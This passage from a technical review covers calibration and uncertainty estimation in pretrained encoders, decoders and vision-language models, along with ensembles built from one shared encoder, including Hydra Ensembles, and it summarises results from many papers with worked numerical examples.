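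CLIP and SigLIP can also classify images without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot use. The vision encoder turns an image into a vector, a text encoder does the same for each class name, and the similarities between the image and the names serve as logits. Minderer and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.044 and accuracy of 74.3% for zero-shot CLIP over ten specialized datasets. The ECE ranges from 0.016 on everyday objects to 0.091 on satellite photographs.

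*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), by contrast, describes the raw probabilities of CLIP and SigLIP as nearly uniform, and so badly underconfident. The difference probably comes from the scale of the logits. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, and if the right class scores 0.30 and nine others score 0.20, a softmax gives the right class a probability of only 0.11. CLIP normally multiplies similarities by a factor it learned in training, about 100, which raises that probability above 0.999 without changing the encoder or the ranking of classes.

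The second paper also proposes a way to set the temperature after the data has changed. The method takes an ordinary classifier trained for the task and chooses the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities closest to that classifier's on the new, unlabelled images. This avoids reusing a temperature from the old data, but the classifier tends to be overconfident under shift, so matching it can pass some of that overconfidence on to CLIP.

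## Are language encoders calibrated, and what changes when a decoder writes the answer?

Fine-tuned language encoders are usually overconfident, especially on text from a new source. Temperature scaling therefore tends to help on unfamiliar data too, as it does with overconfident vision models. But when a decoder writes the answer word by word, it is not obvious which number to use as the confidence.

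### BERT and RoBERTa on unfamiliar text

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) fine-tuned BERT and its successor RoBERTa on three tasks. It tested each model on held-out text from the dataset used for fine-tuning and on a harder dataset from another source.

- In inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training used the SNLI dataset, and the harder test was MNLI, which covers several genres.
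- In paraphrase detection, the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora (the QQP dataset) mean the same. The harder test used tweets.
- In commonsense reasoning, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. Training used SWAG, and the harder test was HellaSWAG, whose examples exploit the statistical biases of pretrained models.

For comparison, they trained two much smaller networks without a pretrained transformer. The table includes ESIM, the more accurate of the two on most tests. All values are ECE. The last two columns show RoBERTa with temperature scaling alone and with label smoothing alone.

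| Test data | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled | RoBERTa, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.064 |
| MNLI (new) | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| QQP (familiar) | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.061 |
| Tweets (new) | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.088 |
| HellaSWAG (new) | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.021 |

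Pretraining helps most on MNLI, where ESIM's ECE is 3.5 times RoBERTa's. On the tweets, the pretrained encoders have no advantage over ESIM. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82.5% on SWAG to 41.7% on HellaSWAG. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 54% on HellaSWAG. RoBERTa's confidence therefore fell a long way on the harder text, but not enough to match its accuracy.

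Desai and Durrett fitted each temperature on familiar text only, then used it on both test sets. They also worked out the best temperature for the new text. For RoBERTa on inference, the fitted value was 1.16 and the best value for MNLI was 1.25, so the fitted temperature worked well there. The gap was larger on paraphrases, where the fitted value was 1.39 and the best value for tweets was 2.79, and on commonsense reasoning, where the fitted value was 1.10 and the best value for HellaSWAG was 2.77. BERT's fitted value on SWAG was 0.99, which made its calibration on HellaSWAG very slightly worse, and the best value was 3.61. A fitted temperature thus carries over to mildly different text, but the familiar data doesn't show how much larger it should be for a severe shift.

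Label smoothing had nearly the opposite effect. It raised both encoders' ECE on all three familiar datasets. On unfamiliar data, it cut RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 0.119 to 0.021 and BERT's on MNLI from 0.070 to 0.037, but slightly raised RoBERTa's on MNLI. This resembles the cancellation in vision models, where an underconfident model is well calibrated only for a particular amount of shift. Temperature scaling usually corrects underconfidence on familiar data, but here it made the smoothed models' calibration worse, raising RoBERTa's ECE on SNLI from 0.064 to 0.087.

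### Choosing an encoder, a size and a training loss

*Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) compared 120 combinations of encoder, size, uncertainty method and training loss. The tasks were natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and sentiment analysis. For sentiment analysis, film reviews were the familiar text and restaurant reviews were the new text.

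Xiao and colleagues tested five encoders with 109 to 140 million parameters: BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. ELECTRA had the lowest or joint lowest ECE on every task, on both familiar and new text. It also made the fewest errors and was the best at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. ELECTRA was trained to spot words that another network had replaced, rather than to fill in masked words as BERT was. The researchers suggest that this helped because ELECTRA learns from every word and never sees artificial mask symbols. They also suggest that a larger pretraining corpus improves calibration, since BERT had the smallest corpus (16 gigabytes) and the worst ECE on familiar text. However, corpus size can't explain ELECTRA's lead over RoBERTa and XLNet, because all three had 161 gigabytes.

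The five encoders ranked in broadly the same order across tasks and domains, except that XLNet got much worse on new text. So a ranking can hold across tasks, at least when every encoder feeds the same kind of small head.

Larger versions, with 335 to 350 million parameters, were slightly worse calibrated on familiar text but better calibrated on new text. Minderer and colleagues had found the same pattern in vision models. On commonsense reasoning, however, the larger versions were better calibrated on both kinds of text.

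Of the four uncertainty methods, temperature scaling reduced ECE most. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages ten runs with random parts of the network switched off, was second, and an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies was third. A Bayesian output layer raised ECE. The ensemble may have been weak because all five copies started from the same pretrained weights. The successful methods helped more on new text than on familiar text, as one would expect for overconfident models.

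Xiao and colleagues compared training losses only on BERT and recommended focal loss, which multiplies the NLL of each example by (1 − p)^γ. Here p is the probability given to the correct class, and γ is 3 for most examples and 5 for those with p below 0.2. At p = 0.9 and γ = 3, the multiplier is 0.001, so raising the probability from 0.9 towards 1 barely reduces the loss. Focal loss gave competitively low ECE on both familiar and new text, while label smoothing again did better on new text.

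### When the encoder labels every word

In some language tasks, a small head labels every word of a sentence, which falls between making a single prediction and making a decoder's many linked predictions. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, studied two such tasks, finding names in Danish news and tagging parts of speech in Finnish, along with a third task of classifying whole English voice commands. They compared five models that used LSTMs, an older kind of network, trained from scratch, with three that used pretrained BERTs.

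In the Danish results, BERT's uncertainty was good at detecting the shift from news to tweets but became less useful for finding errors within the tweets. The BERT models' uncertainty separated news from tweets with an AUROC of 0.86, while a plain LSTM's was at chance, 0.50. For the BERT model whose uncertainty was most useful on news, Kendall's τ between a word's uncertainty and its loss fell from 0.56 on news to 0.25 on tweets. For the plain LSTM, it fell only from 0.50 to 0.47.

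More training data widened this split. It made the BERT models better at telling news from tweets, but on the tweets, uncertainty tracked loss best in the models with the least training data. Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning gradually erases features that indicate uncertainty. The effect was smaller on the other datasets, and the Danish test had only 109 tweets, so the finding is better treated as a warning than as a general rule.

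They also averaged the uncertainty over all the words in a sentence. The correlation between this average and the sentence's loss (higher is better) was often negative in Danish and Finnish, even for models with a positive correlation for single words. Taking the most uncertain word instead gave similar results. An uncertainty score that works for single predictions can therefore fail when combined across a longer output, even with the encoder and head unchanged.

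### Newer encoders, and decoders used as classifiers

Recent encoders are still overconfident. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) tested twelve fine-tuned BERT-family encoders and found all of them overconfident. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of each to below 0.011 on 22,380 test texts.

In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) trained six encoders, called Crivo, that choose from options supplied with each question. They have between 17 million and 1 billion parameters and build on Ettin, a family that follows the design of ModernBERT. On 37 benchmarks, ECE rose from 0.076 for the smallest encoder to 0.158 for the largest, while the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.29 to 0.16. The larger encoders were more overconfident, but their confidence was a better guide to which answers to trust.

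On 145 tasks that they weren't trained on, the Crivo encoders' accuracy ranged from 41% to 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. But they were so overconfident that their Brier scores were no better than if they had given every option the same probability.

A decoder can also classify text. It reads the text and the options, and the probabilities it gives each option as its next words serve as class probabilities. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) compared encoders and decoders in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, using social-media texts that expressed joy, sadness, anger or fear. They fine-tuned two encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, and used two Qwen3.5 decoders without training them on the task.

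| Model | ECE | ECE, recalibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai, trained on the target dataset | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.305 |
| XLM-EMO, trained on the target dataset | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.308 |
| tabularisai, trained on another dataset | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.527 |
| XLM-EMO, trained on another dataset | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.443 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.403 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.309 |

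Fitting a temperature on labelled texts from the target dataset removes most of the decoders' initial advantage in calibration. The average temperature for the encoders was 2.8, so they were far too confident. When Piccolo and colleagues instead reused a temperature from the dataset that an encoder was trained on, its ECE on other datasets fell to between 0.10 and 0.12. The reused temperature gave about two-thirds of the improvement expected from fitting a new one.

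This experiment compares fine-tuned models with models that had no training on the task, so it doesn't show whether encoders or decoders are better calibrated in general. A fairer test would use the Ettin encoders and matching decoders from *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), which were trained with the same recipe at the same sizes. The encoders are more accurate at classification. On MNLI, one with 400 million parameters beats a decoder with 1 billion. The same pairs could show whether the architecture affects calibration.

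Decoder classifiers also have a problem that a linear head doesn't. The names of the options can be several tokens long (tokens are the words or word fragments that a decoder writes one at a time), and the confidence depends on whether the tokens' log-probabilities are added or averaged, which are both common ways to score an option. Suppose both options are four tokens long, and the decoder gives the first a total probability of 0.16 and the second 0.01. Adding gives the first option a confidence of 0.16 / 0.17 = 0.94. Averaging takes the fourth root of each probability, which gives 0.63 and 0.32 and a confidence of 0.67. Here, averaging is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 4.

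*When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) found that the scoring rule can change which of two decoders is better calibrated on a biomedical task. When the scores were sums, the decoder BioMistral had an ECE between 0.063 and 0.117, while an instruction-tuned decoder had one between 0.196 and 0.270. When the scores were averages, the instruction-tuned decoder was better calibrated in all six matched conditions, though accuracy hardly changed. Ranking decoders by ECE may therefore measure how well one scoring rule suits each of them.

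Even the order of the options can matter. When Stekel shuffled them, the Crivo encoders changed 12% to 23% of their answers, while two small decoders that answered by choosing a letter changed 67% to 76%. Much of the decoders' confidence must have depended on an option's position in the list rather than its content, though known corrections for this bias would reduce the effect.

### When a decoder writes freely

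Without a list of options, a decoder can produce any sequence of tokens. It computes the probability of an answer s to a question x by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | s₁, x) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) · …

The product of the token probabilities is a poor measure of confidence in an answer, partly because it shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and fifty give 0.08, even if the longer answer is just as likely to be correct. Averaging the log-probabilities removes the effect of length, but it assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which isn't always true.

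Errors also build up, because a decoder conditions each token on those it has already written. If it names the wrong city early on, it may go on to describe that city with high confidence at every step. The effect of a temperature also accumulates across tokens. If it lowers each of ten token probabilities from 0.95 to 0.90, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.60 to 0.35. A temperature that calibrates single tokens therefore doesn't necessarily calibrate whole answers.

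Another difficulty is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a decoder gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Its most likely output has a probability of only 0.5, but its probability of answering correctly is 0.9.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

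H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. For the three wordings, it is 0.94. If the second wording were "Rome" instead of "It's Paris", the entropy would still be 0.94, even though the decoder's probability would then be split mostly between two cities. Kuhn and colleagues therefore compute semantic entropy, which adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before taking the entropy. With "It's Paris", this gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy falls to 0.33. With "Rome", no two answers share a meaning, so the entropy stays at 0.94.

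Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method samples several from the decoder, and fewer than 20 are often enough. An encoder, DeBERTa, then compares each pair of answers in the context of the question and groups them together if each implies the other. In tests with decoders of up to 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy was a better predictor of which answers were correct than ordinary entropy or asking the decoder whether its answer was true.

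Semantic entropy can rank answers by uncertainty without being a calibrated probability. It measures how consistent the answers are, so a decoder that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, just like one that is always right.

Semantic entropy also depends on a second model to judge whether answers mean the same thing, and that model can make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of DeBERTa's judgements by hand and found that 92.7% were correct on one dataset and 95.5% on another. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), several grouping methods agreed with a human on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the pairwise check with distances between an encoder's representations of the answers, so the uncertainty score depends directly on those representations.

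Measuring calibration also requires deciding which free-form answers are correct. For short answers, a language model can do this reliably. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) used one to mark answers to questions about images, and it agreed with human markers on 98.3% of 350 answers. Longer texts are harder to mark because a paragraph can be partly right. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, concludes that existing metrics don't capture the range of meanings in longer answers.

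One way around these problems is to treat confidence as a classification problem again. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024), a thesis that also includes the three-language study, trains a separate model to predict a large language model's confidence from its input and written answer. Because this model predicts only whether the answer is right, ordinary calibration measures apply to it. It still needs examples that a judge has already marked.

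### Does the image affect the decoder's confidence?

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, which a text decoder takes as input along with the question. The confidence comes from the decoder, so it may not reflect what the encoder detected. Researchers can test this by changing or removing the image.

In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) did so with LLaVA, a vision-language model built on the language model Vicuna. They asked it 4,500 questions about photographs, then replaced each photograph with a detailed written description. Finally, they used an image generator to make a new picture from each description.

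| What LLaVA received with the question | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.3% | 0.088 |
| Written description | 72.3% | 0.254 |
| Picture generated from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 |

With the description, LLaVA was overconfident at most confidence levels. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.98, compared with at most 0.97 with the original photograph. In that case, its confidence didn't fall even though its accuracy fell by 16 points. RoBERTa's confidence, by contrast, dropped sharply on HellaSWAG.

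The generated pictures contained no facts about the original photograph that the description lacked, yet they restored most of the accuracy and more than half of the calibration. So part of the problem must be that LLaVA works badly without visual input, even when it has the relevant information in words. The image generator's general knowledge of how scenes look may also have helped.

Multimodal training made LLaVA's decoder less accurate and worse calibrated on plain text than Vicuna, its original language model. On multiple-choice questions that need no picture, Vicuna had an accuracy of 53.9% and an ECE of 0.201, while LLaVA had an accuracy of 39.8% and an ECE of 0.420. When Kim and colleagues computed confidence from semantic entropy instead, ECE fell to 0.071 for Vicuna and 0.120 for LLaVA, so LLaVA was still worse calibrated.

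The proposed remedy is a small module that predicts from the text what the vision encoder's output might have been. It cut LLaVA's ECE on these questions from 0.420 to 0.037 and raised its accuracy to 62.2%. But the module was trained on 2,000 questions of the same kind, and LLaVA's accuracy with it is well above Vicuna's. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning the task rather than from replacing the missing image.

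Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a missing image to improve confidence. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict whether a vision-language model would answer correctly. Its input was the decoder's final-layer representation just before the answer began, so the probe is much like a classification head on a frozen model. During training, they also ran each question with a black image. For questions that the model had answered correctly, they penalized the probe by

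max(0, γ − (p_real − p_black)),

where p_real and p_black are the probe's confidences with the two images and γ is the required gap. The probe thus learned to be more confident when the real image was present. In use it needs only the real image.

The probes were trained on one set of questions about everyday images and tested on that set and six others, including medical images and financial charts. Averaged over five vision-language models, the probes with black images had an ECE of 0.071 and an AUROC of 0.786 for separating right answers from wrong ones. A similar probe without the black images had an ECE of 0.093 and an AUROC of 0.766. Asking the models to state their own confidence gave an ECE of 0.275 and an AUROC of 0.656. The probe with black images had the highest AUROC for all five models, but the lowest ECE for only three.

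The decoder's representation therefore contains information about whether an answer is right, and a probe can extract it even when the model's stated confidence is poor. Removing only the black-image penalty lowered AUROC by 3.3 points, which is fairly strong evidence that the black images helped. However, this evidence comes almost entirely from short answers, since only 60 of the 30,514 test questions called for open-ended ones.

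Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence more carefully. *VL-Calibration* (2026) has the model give one confidence for its reading of the image and another for its reasoning, then combines them with the harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. For example, 0.3 for the image and 0.9 for the reasoning give 0.45.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) casts doubt on whether the model's stated visual confidence depends on the image. The paper's experiments varied the visual part of the model's written reasoning and measured how much the distribution of this confidence changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was at most 0.1 in roughly 64% to 73% of cases for the original model and 70% to 79% after VL-Calibration training, so training made the stated confidence depend even less on the visual part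 of the reasoning. These experiments don't rule out that it depends on the image directly.

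## Do ensembles work when every member starts from the same encoder?

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, and it helps most when they make different mistakes. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder tend to make similar mistakes, so their ensembles usually gain less than ensembles of separately pretrained networks. Pretraining several encoders takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for less compute-intensive ways to make the members differ.

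### What disagreement between members measures

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the standard method. A deep ensemble trains M copies of a network separately, each from its own random starting weights and with the training examples in its own random order. It then averages their predicted probabilities:

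p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x)

Here pₘ(y | x) is the probability that member m assigns to class y for input x. The paper recommends five members, each trained on all the data. Training each member on its own random resample of the data, a traditional way to make members differ, led to worse results, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Suppose three members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.7, and the entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.61 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The members' own entropies are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.61, which average 0.42. The remaining 0.19 is disagreement:

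total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

0.61 = 0.42 + 0.19

If all three members had given 0.7, the total would still be 0.61, but the disagreement would be zero. Researchers usually interpret the members' average entropy as a measure of data uncertainty and their disagreement as a measure of model uncertainty. All the members fit the training data, so they should agree wherever that data determines the answer, but they can disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

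This interpretation assumes that the members represent the range of plausible models. If they all inherit the same weakness, their disagreement can be close to zero even when their shared answer is wrong.

Disagreement among members also determines how much averaging helps. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues show in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that an ensemble's Brier score is lower, and so better, than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their probabilities, summed over classes. If the first class is correct in the example, the members score 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98, an average of 0.34. The ensemble scores 0.18, and the difference of 0.16 is the summed variance. If all three members gave that class a probability of 0.7, the variance would be zero and averaging would not improve the score.

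The ensemble's NLL also can't be worse than the average of its members' NLLs, though an ensemble can still be worse than its best member, as it is here. Its ECE can be worse than even the members' average.

### Why members with a shared encoder agree

With a frozen encoder, every member receives the same representation z, and only the heads differ. If the heads are linear, the training loss is convex in their weights, and adding weight decay gives it a single minimum. Training therefore moves every head towards the same weights, whatever its random start. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) calls this problem diversity collapse and adds a training objective that encourages the heads to behave differently on inputs unlike the clean training data.

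Fine-tuning lets the members differ more, but often not by much. According to *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022), copies of BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds differ in the head's starting weights, the order of the data and which parts of the network dropout switches off. Their other weights stay close to the pretrained ones, and ensembling them usually helps only a little. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced ECE less than temperature scaling did.

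Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured how much accuracy ensembles lose when all their members start from the same pretrained network. They pretrained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, five separate times, then compared ensembles of five models fine-tuned from one of these networks with ensembles that used all five. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100 and on SUN-397, a set of scene photographs.

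| Pretraining and target task | One model | Five models, same start | Five models, different starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, CIFAR-100 | 84.5 | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| Without labels, CIFAR-100 | 86.0 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| Without labels, SUN-397 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 67.0 |

The ensembles with a shared start achieved half to two-thirds of the gain. Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured diversity as the share of images on which two members chose different classes, divided by the larger of their error rates. In the first row of the table, this ratio was 0.60 with a shared start and 0.83 with different starts.

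They also measured accuracy along the straight line between one member's weights and another's. When the members shared a starting point, accuracy never dropped much, so they lay in the same basin, a connected region of weights that all work well. Networks trained from different random weights usually end up in different basins.

These experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, and mostly used a convolutional network. A smaller test with Swin, a vision transformer, gave broadly similar results. But on chest X-rays the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well, so separate pretraining may matter less when the task's images are very different from the pretraining images.

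Members can also differ more while staying in one basin. Sadrtdinov and colleagues' method, StarSSE, fine-tunes one model, then copies it several times and trains each copy further, typically with a higher learning rate. With label-based pretraining on SUN-397, it raised ensemble accuracy from 62.2% to 64.2%, close to the 64.7% from different starts. It also beat ordinary fine-tuned ensembles with a CLIP vision transformer on ImageNet. However, StarSSE ensembles were less robust than ordinary ones on corrupted images because their members had overfitted. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) also reports ensembles within one basin that come increasingly close to deep ensembles in accuracy. A single basin can therefore contain good, varied members, but they are harder to find.

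A simpler solution is to start from several existing encoders. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) draws its members from a pool of pretrained networks and uses a quick nearest-neighbour test to choose which to fine-tune. Roschewitz and colleagues' best ensembles could also combine encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP, so their success doesn't show that one shared encoder is enough.

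### Four cheaper designs

A deep ensemble of three models needs about three times the memory and computation of one. Some designs reduce this by sharing weights between members. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a common size in ViT, has 589,824 weights, so three separate copies have about 1.77 million.

**BatchEnsemble** gives all members one weight matrix W and two short vectors each, rₘ and sₘ. Member m's weights are

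Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘsₘᵀ),

where ∘ means multiplying matching entries. The matrix rₘsₘᵀ has rank one, so each member can only rescale the rows and columns of W. Three members add just 4,608 numbers to the layer. This may be too little freedom: *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble closely matched a single model in accuracy, calibration and OOD detection.

**LoRA ensembles** add a small correction to the shared weights:

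Wₘ = W + BₘAₘ,

where Bₘ has only a few columns and Aₘ equally few rows. With four of each, a member adds 6,144 numbers to the layer. Mühlematter (2026), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, applies these corrections to a pretrained transformer's attention layers. The paper reports accuracy equal to or better than that of separately trained members, with better calibration.

**Packed-Ensembles** split one network into several narrower ones that run in parallel. They do this with grouped layers, in which each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs. Splitting the example layer into three groups of 256 leaves 196,608 weights. The members are more independent than in the other designs, but each has less capacity, so developers usually widen the whole network to compensate.

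**MIMO**, short for multi-input multi-output, trains one network to classify several images at once, with a separate output for each. The network has to develop partly separate pathways to keep the images apart. At test time, it receives several copies of the same image and averages the outputs.

*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) compared all four designs with its own method, Hydra Ensembles, using three members and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on 13 million images. Its deep ensemble was a strong competitor because each member was pretrained separately. MIMO and Packed-Ensembles also had their own pretraining, while BatchEnsemble and LoRA started from the already pretrained encoder.

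In the table, accuracy and AUROC are percentages. AUROC is for OOD detection with the maximum softmax probability, averaged over several OOD datasets.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 80.67 | 0.71 | 84.40 | 92.15 | 0.25 | 85.46 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.19 | 0.65 | 85.48 | 93.52 | 0.22 | 86.08 |
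| BatchEnsemble | 80.53 | 0.72 | 84.34 | 92.19 | 0.26 | 86.27 |
| LoRA ensemble | 80.68 | 0.71 | 84.24 | 92.14 | 0.26 | 85.77 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 79.23 | 0.78 | 83.26 | 90.63 | 0.31 | 86.99 |
| MIMO | 80.59 | 0.72 | 83.63 | 92.62 | 0.23 | 88.08 |
| One pruned model, Taylor | 80.68 | 0.79 | 84.38 | 91.59 | 0.31 | 88.79 |
| One pruned model, circuit | 80.22 | 0.77 | 85.71 | 91.67 | 0.30 | 89.77 |
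| Hydra, Taylor | 81.20 | 0.75 | 85.36 | 92.00 | 0.28 | 88.89 |
| Hydra, circuit | 80.88 | 0.74 | 86.29 | 92.11 | 0.28 | 89.43 |

On ImageNet, BatchEnsemble and LoRA performed almost the same as the single model. One LoRA member alone had the same AUROC as all three together, 84.24, so averaging did not improve AUROC. This conflicts with Mühlematter's result, perhaps because the two papers used different settings for the corrections. MIMO improved on the single model on CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet, where one network has to fit three classifiers for 1,000 classes.

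### How Hydra Ensembles work

Hydra Ensembles make their members differ by removing different attention heads from copies of one encoder. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which each compute their own weighted mix of the image patches or word fragments and are separate from the model's output head. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 in total. After the attention heads, each layer has a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each patch or fragment separately.

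The method has four steps:

1. Make three copies of a trained encoder and remove a different set of attention heads from each. On ImageNet, each copy loses 48 of its 144.
2. Fine-tune each copy separately.
3. Merge the copies into one network. Grouped layers keep each member's attention heads separate, while a single MLP in each layer, with the average of the copies' weights, serves all three.
4. Run the merged network once and average the members' predictions.

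In a layer of width d, the attention heads have 4d² weights and the MLP has 8d². Three members that each keep two-thirds of their attention heads have 8d² attention weights in total, so the merged layer, with one MLP, has 16d². A single model has 12d² and a deep ensemble of three has 36d². The whole merged network has 116 million parameters, compared with 87 million for the single model and 260 million for the deep ensemble.

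Averaging the MLPs hardly affected the results, with an AUROC of 86.29 for merged MLPs and 86.26 for separate ones. Averaging probably works because the copies start from the same encoder, so their MLP weights still correspond. The shared start limits diversity, but here it also lets the ensemble use fewer resources.

The Taylor score is one of two ways to choose which attention heads to remove. It multiplies each of a head's weights by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, then averages the absolute values. This estimates how much the loss would change without those weights, and the method removes the heads with the lowest scores.

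The other way is to find a circuit, a smaller part of the network that still performs the task. The search switches off each attention head in turn, tests the network, permanently removes the head whose absence gives the best result, and repeats. Removing 48 of 144 heads this way takes 5,784 tests. Gabetni and colleagues extracted three circuits, one each for accuracy, OOD detection and the average of the two. Selecting heads for OOD detection requires extra validation images from outside the training classes, and they excluded these images from the final tests.

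Their reason for using circuits is that ordinary pruning may do more damage on corrupted data. If pruning changes the weights by a small amount δ, the gap between the loss on corrupted and clean data grows by approximately

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀ(H_corrupted − H_clean)δ,

where g is the gradient of the corrupted loss and each H is a matrix describing how the loss curves. The gap must grow if gᵀδ isn't negative and the corrupted loss curves more steeply in every direction. On ViT, gᵀδ was positive. The full matrices were too expensive to compute, so they checked only the diagonals, which can't establish that the second condition holds.

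Without fine-tuning, Taylor pruning cut ImageNet accuracy from 80.67% to 66.46%, and circuit pruning cut it to 73.61%. But after fine-tuning, the Taylor version of Hydra was more accurate than the circuit version on both clean and corrupted images, so the theory doesn't reliably predict how the finished ensembles perform.

### Do Hydra Ensembles match deep ensembles?

Hydra's uncertainty estimates match or beat those of deep ensembles on some measures but not others, although Gabetni and colleagues describe them as comparable and sometimes better. On ImageNet, the circuit version's AUROC was 0.8 points higher than the deep ensemble's, but its accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Its NLL was 0.74, worse than both the deep ensemble's 0.65 and the single model's 0.71. ECE was about 0.01 for all three, so it doesn't reflect the difference in NLL.

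The AUROC advantage also depends on the kind of OOD image. Hydra scored higher than the deep ensemble on classes similar to ImageNet's (81.39 vs. 78.77) but lower on more distant images (91.19 vs. 92.20).

Most of Hydra's improvement in OOD detection doesn't come from ensembling. A single circuit-pruned model had an AUROC of 85.71 on ImageNet, higher than the deep ensemble's. On CIFAR-100, one pruned model did better than three. The circuit method also used OOD images to choose the attention heads, whereas the deep ensemble was built without them.

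The extra images can't explain the whole gain, because Taylor pruning used none and still raised a single model's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 85.46 to 88.79. Another possible cause is the fine-tuning recipe, since only the pruned models were trained with label smoothing. On ImageNet they also had dropout, stronger data augmentation and up to 120,000 training steps instead of 20,000. Fine-tuning an unpruned model the same way would show how much of the gain comes from pruning. Label smoothing could also explain the higher NLL.

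On ImageNet-C, average accuracy was 57.1% for the deep ensemble, 56.5% for the Taylor version of Hydra, 54.6% for the circuit version and 53.5% for the single model. The Brier scores were 0.55, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.58, respectively. The circuit version, which was best at detecting OOD images, had a slightly worse Brier score on these corrupted images than the single model.

Gabetni and colleagues also measured disagreement, using the same split of entropy as in the example above. When the copies lost the same attention heads and differed only in the order of their training data, disagreement rounded to 0.00, even on OOD images. Removing different heads from each copy raised it to 0.05 on familiar images and 0.12 on OOD images. For the deep ensemble, whose members were pretrained separately, it was 0.06 on familiar images and 0.23 on OOD images. Pruning different heads thus creates disagreement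 that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, but on OOD images it creates only about half as much as separate pretraining. Going from three Hydra members to five raised AUROC by just 0.04 points.

Hydra's speed advantage over the deep ensemble depends on the hardware and number format. In bfloat16, a compact 16-bit format that modern graphics processors handle quickly, Hydra took 1.07 times as long as the single model, while the deep ensemble took 2.99 times as long. Hydra performs about 2.6 times as many multiplications and additions as the single model, and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it also took about 2.6 times as long.

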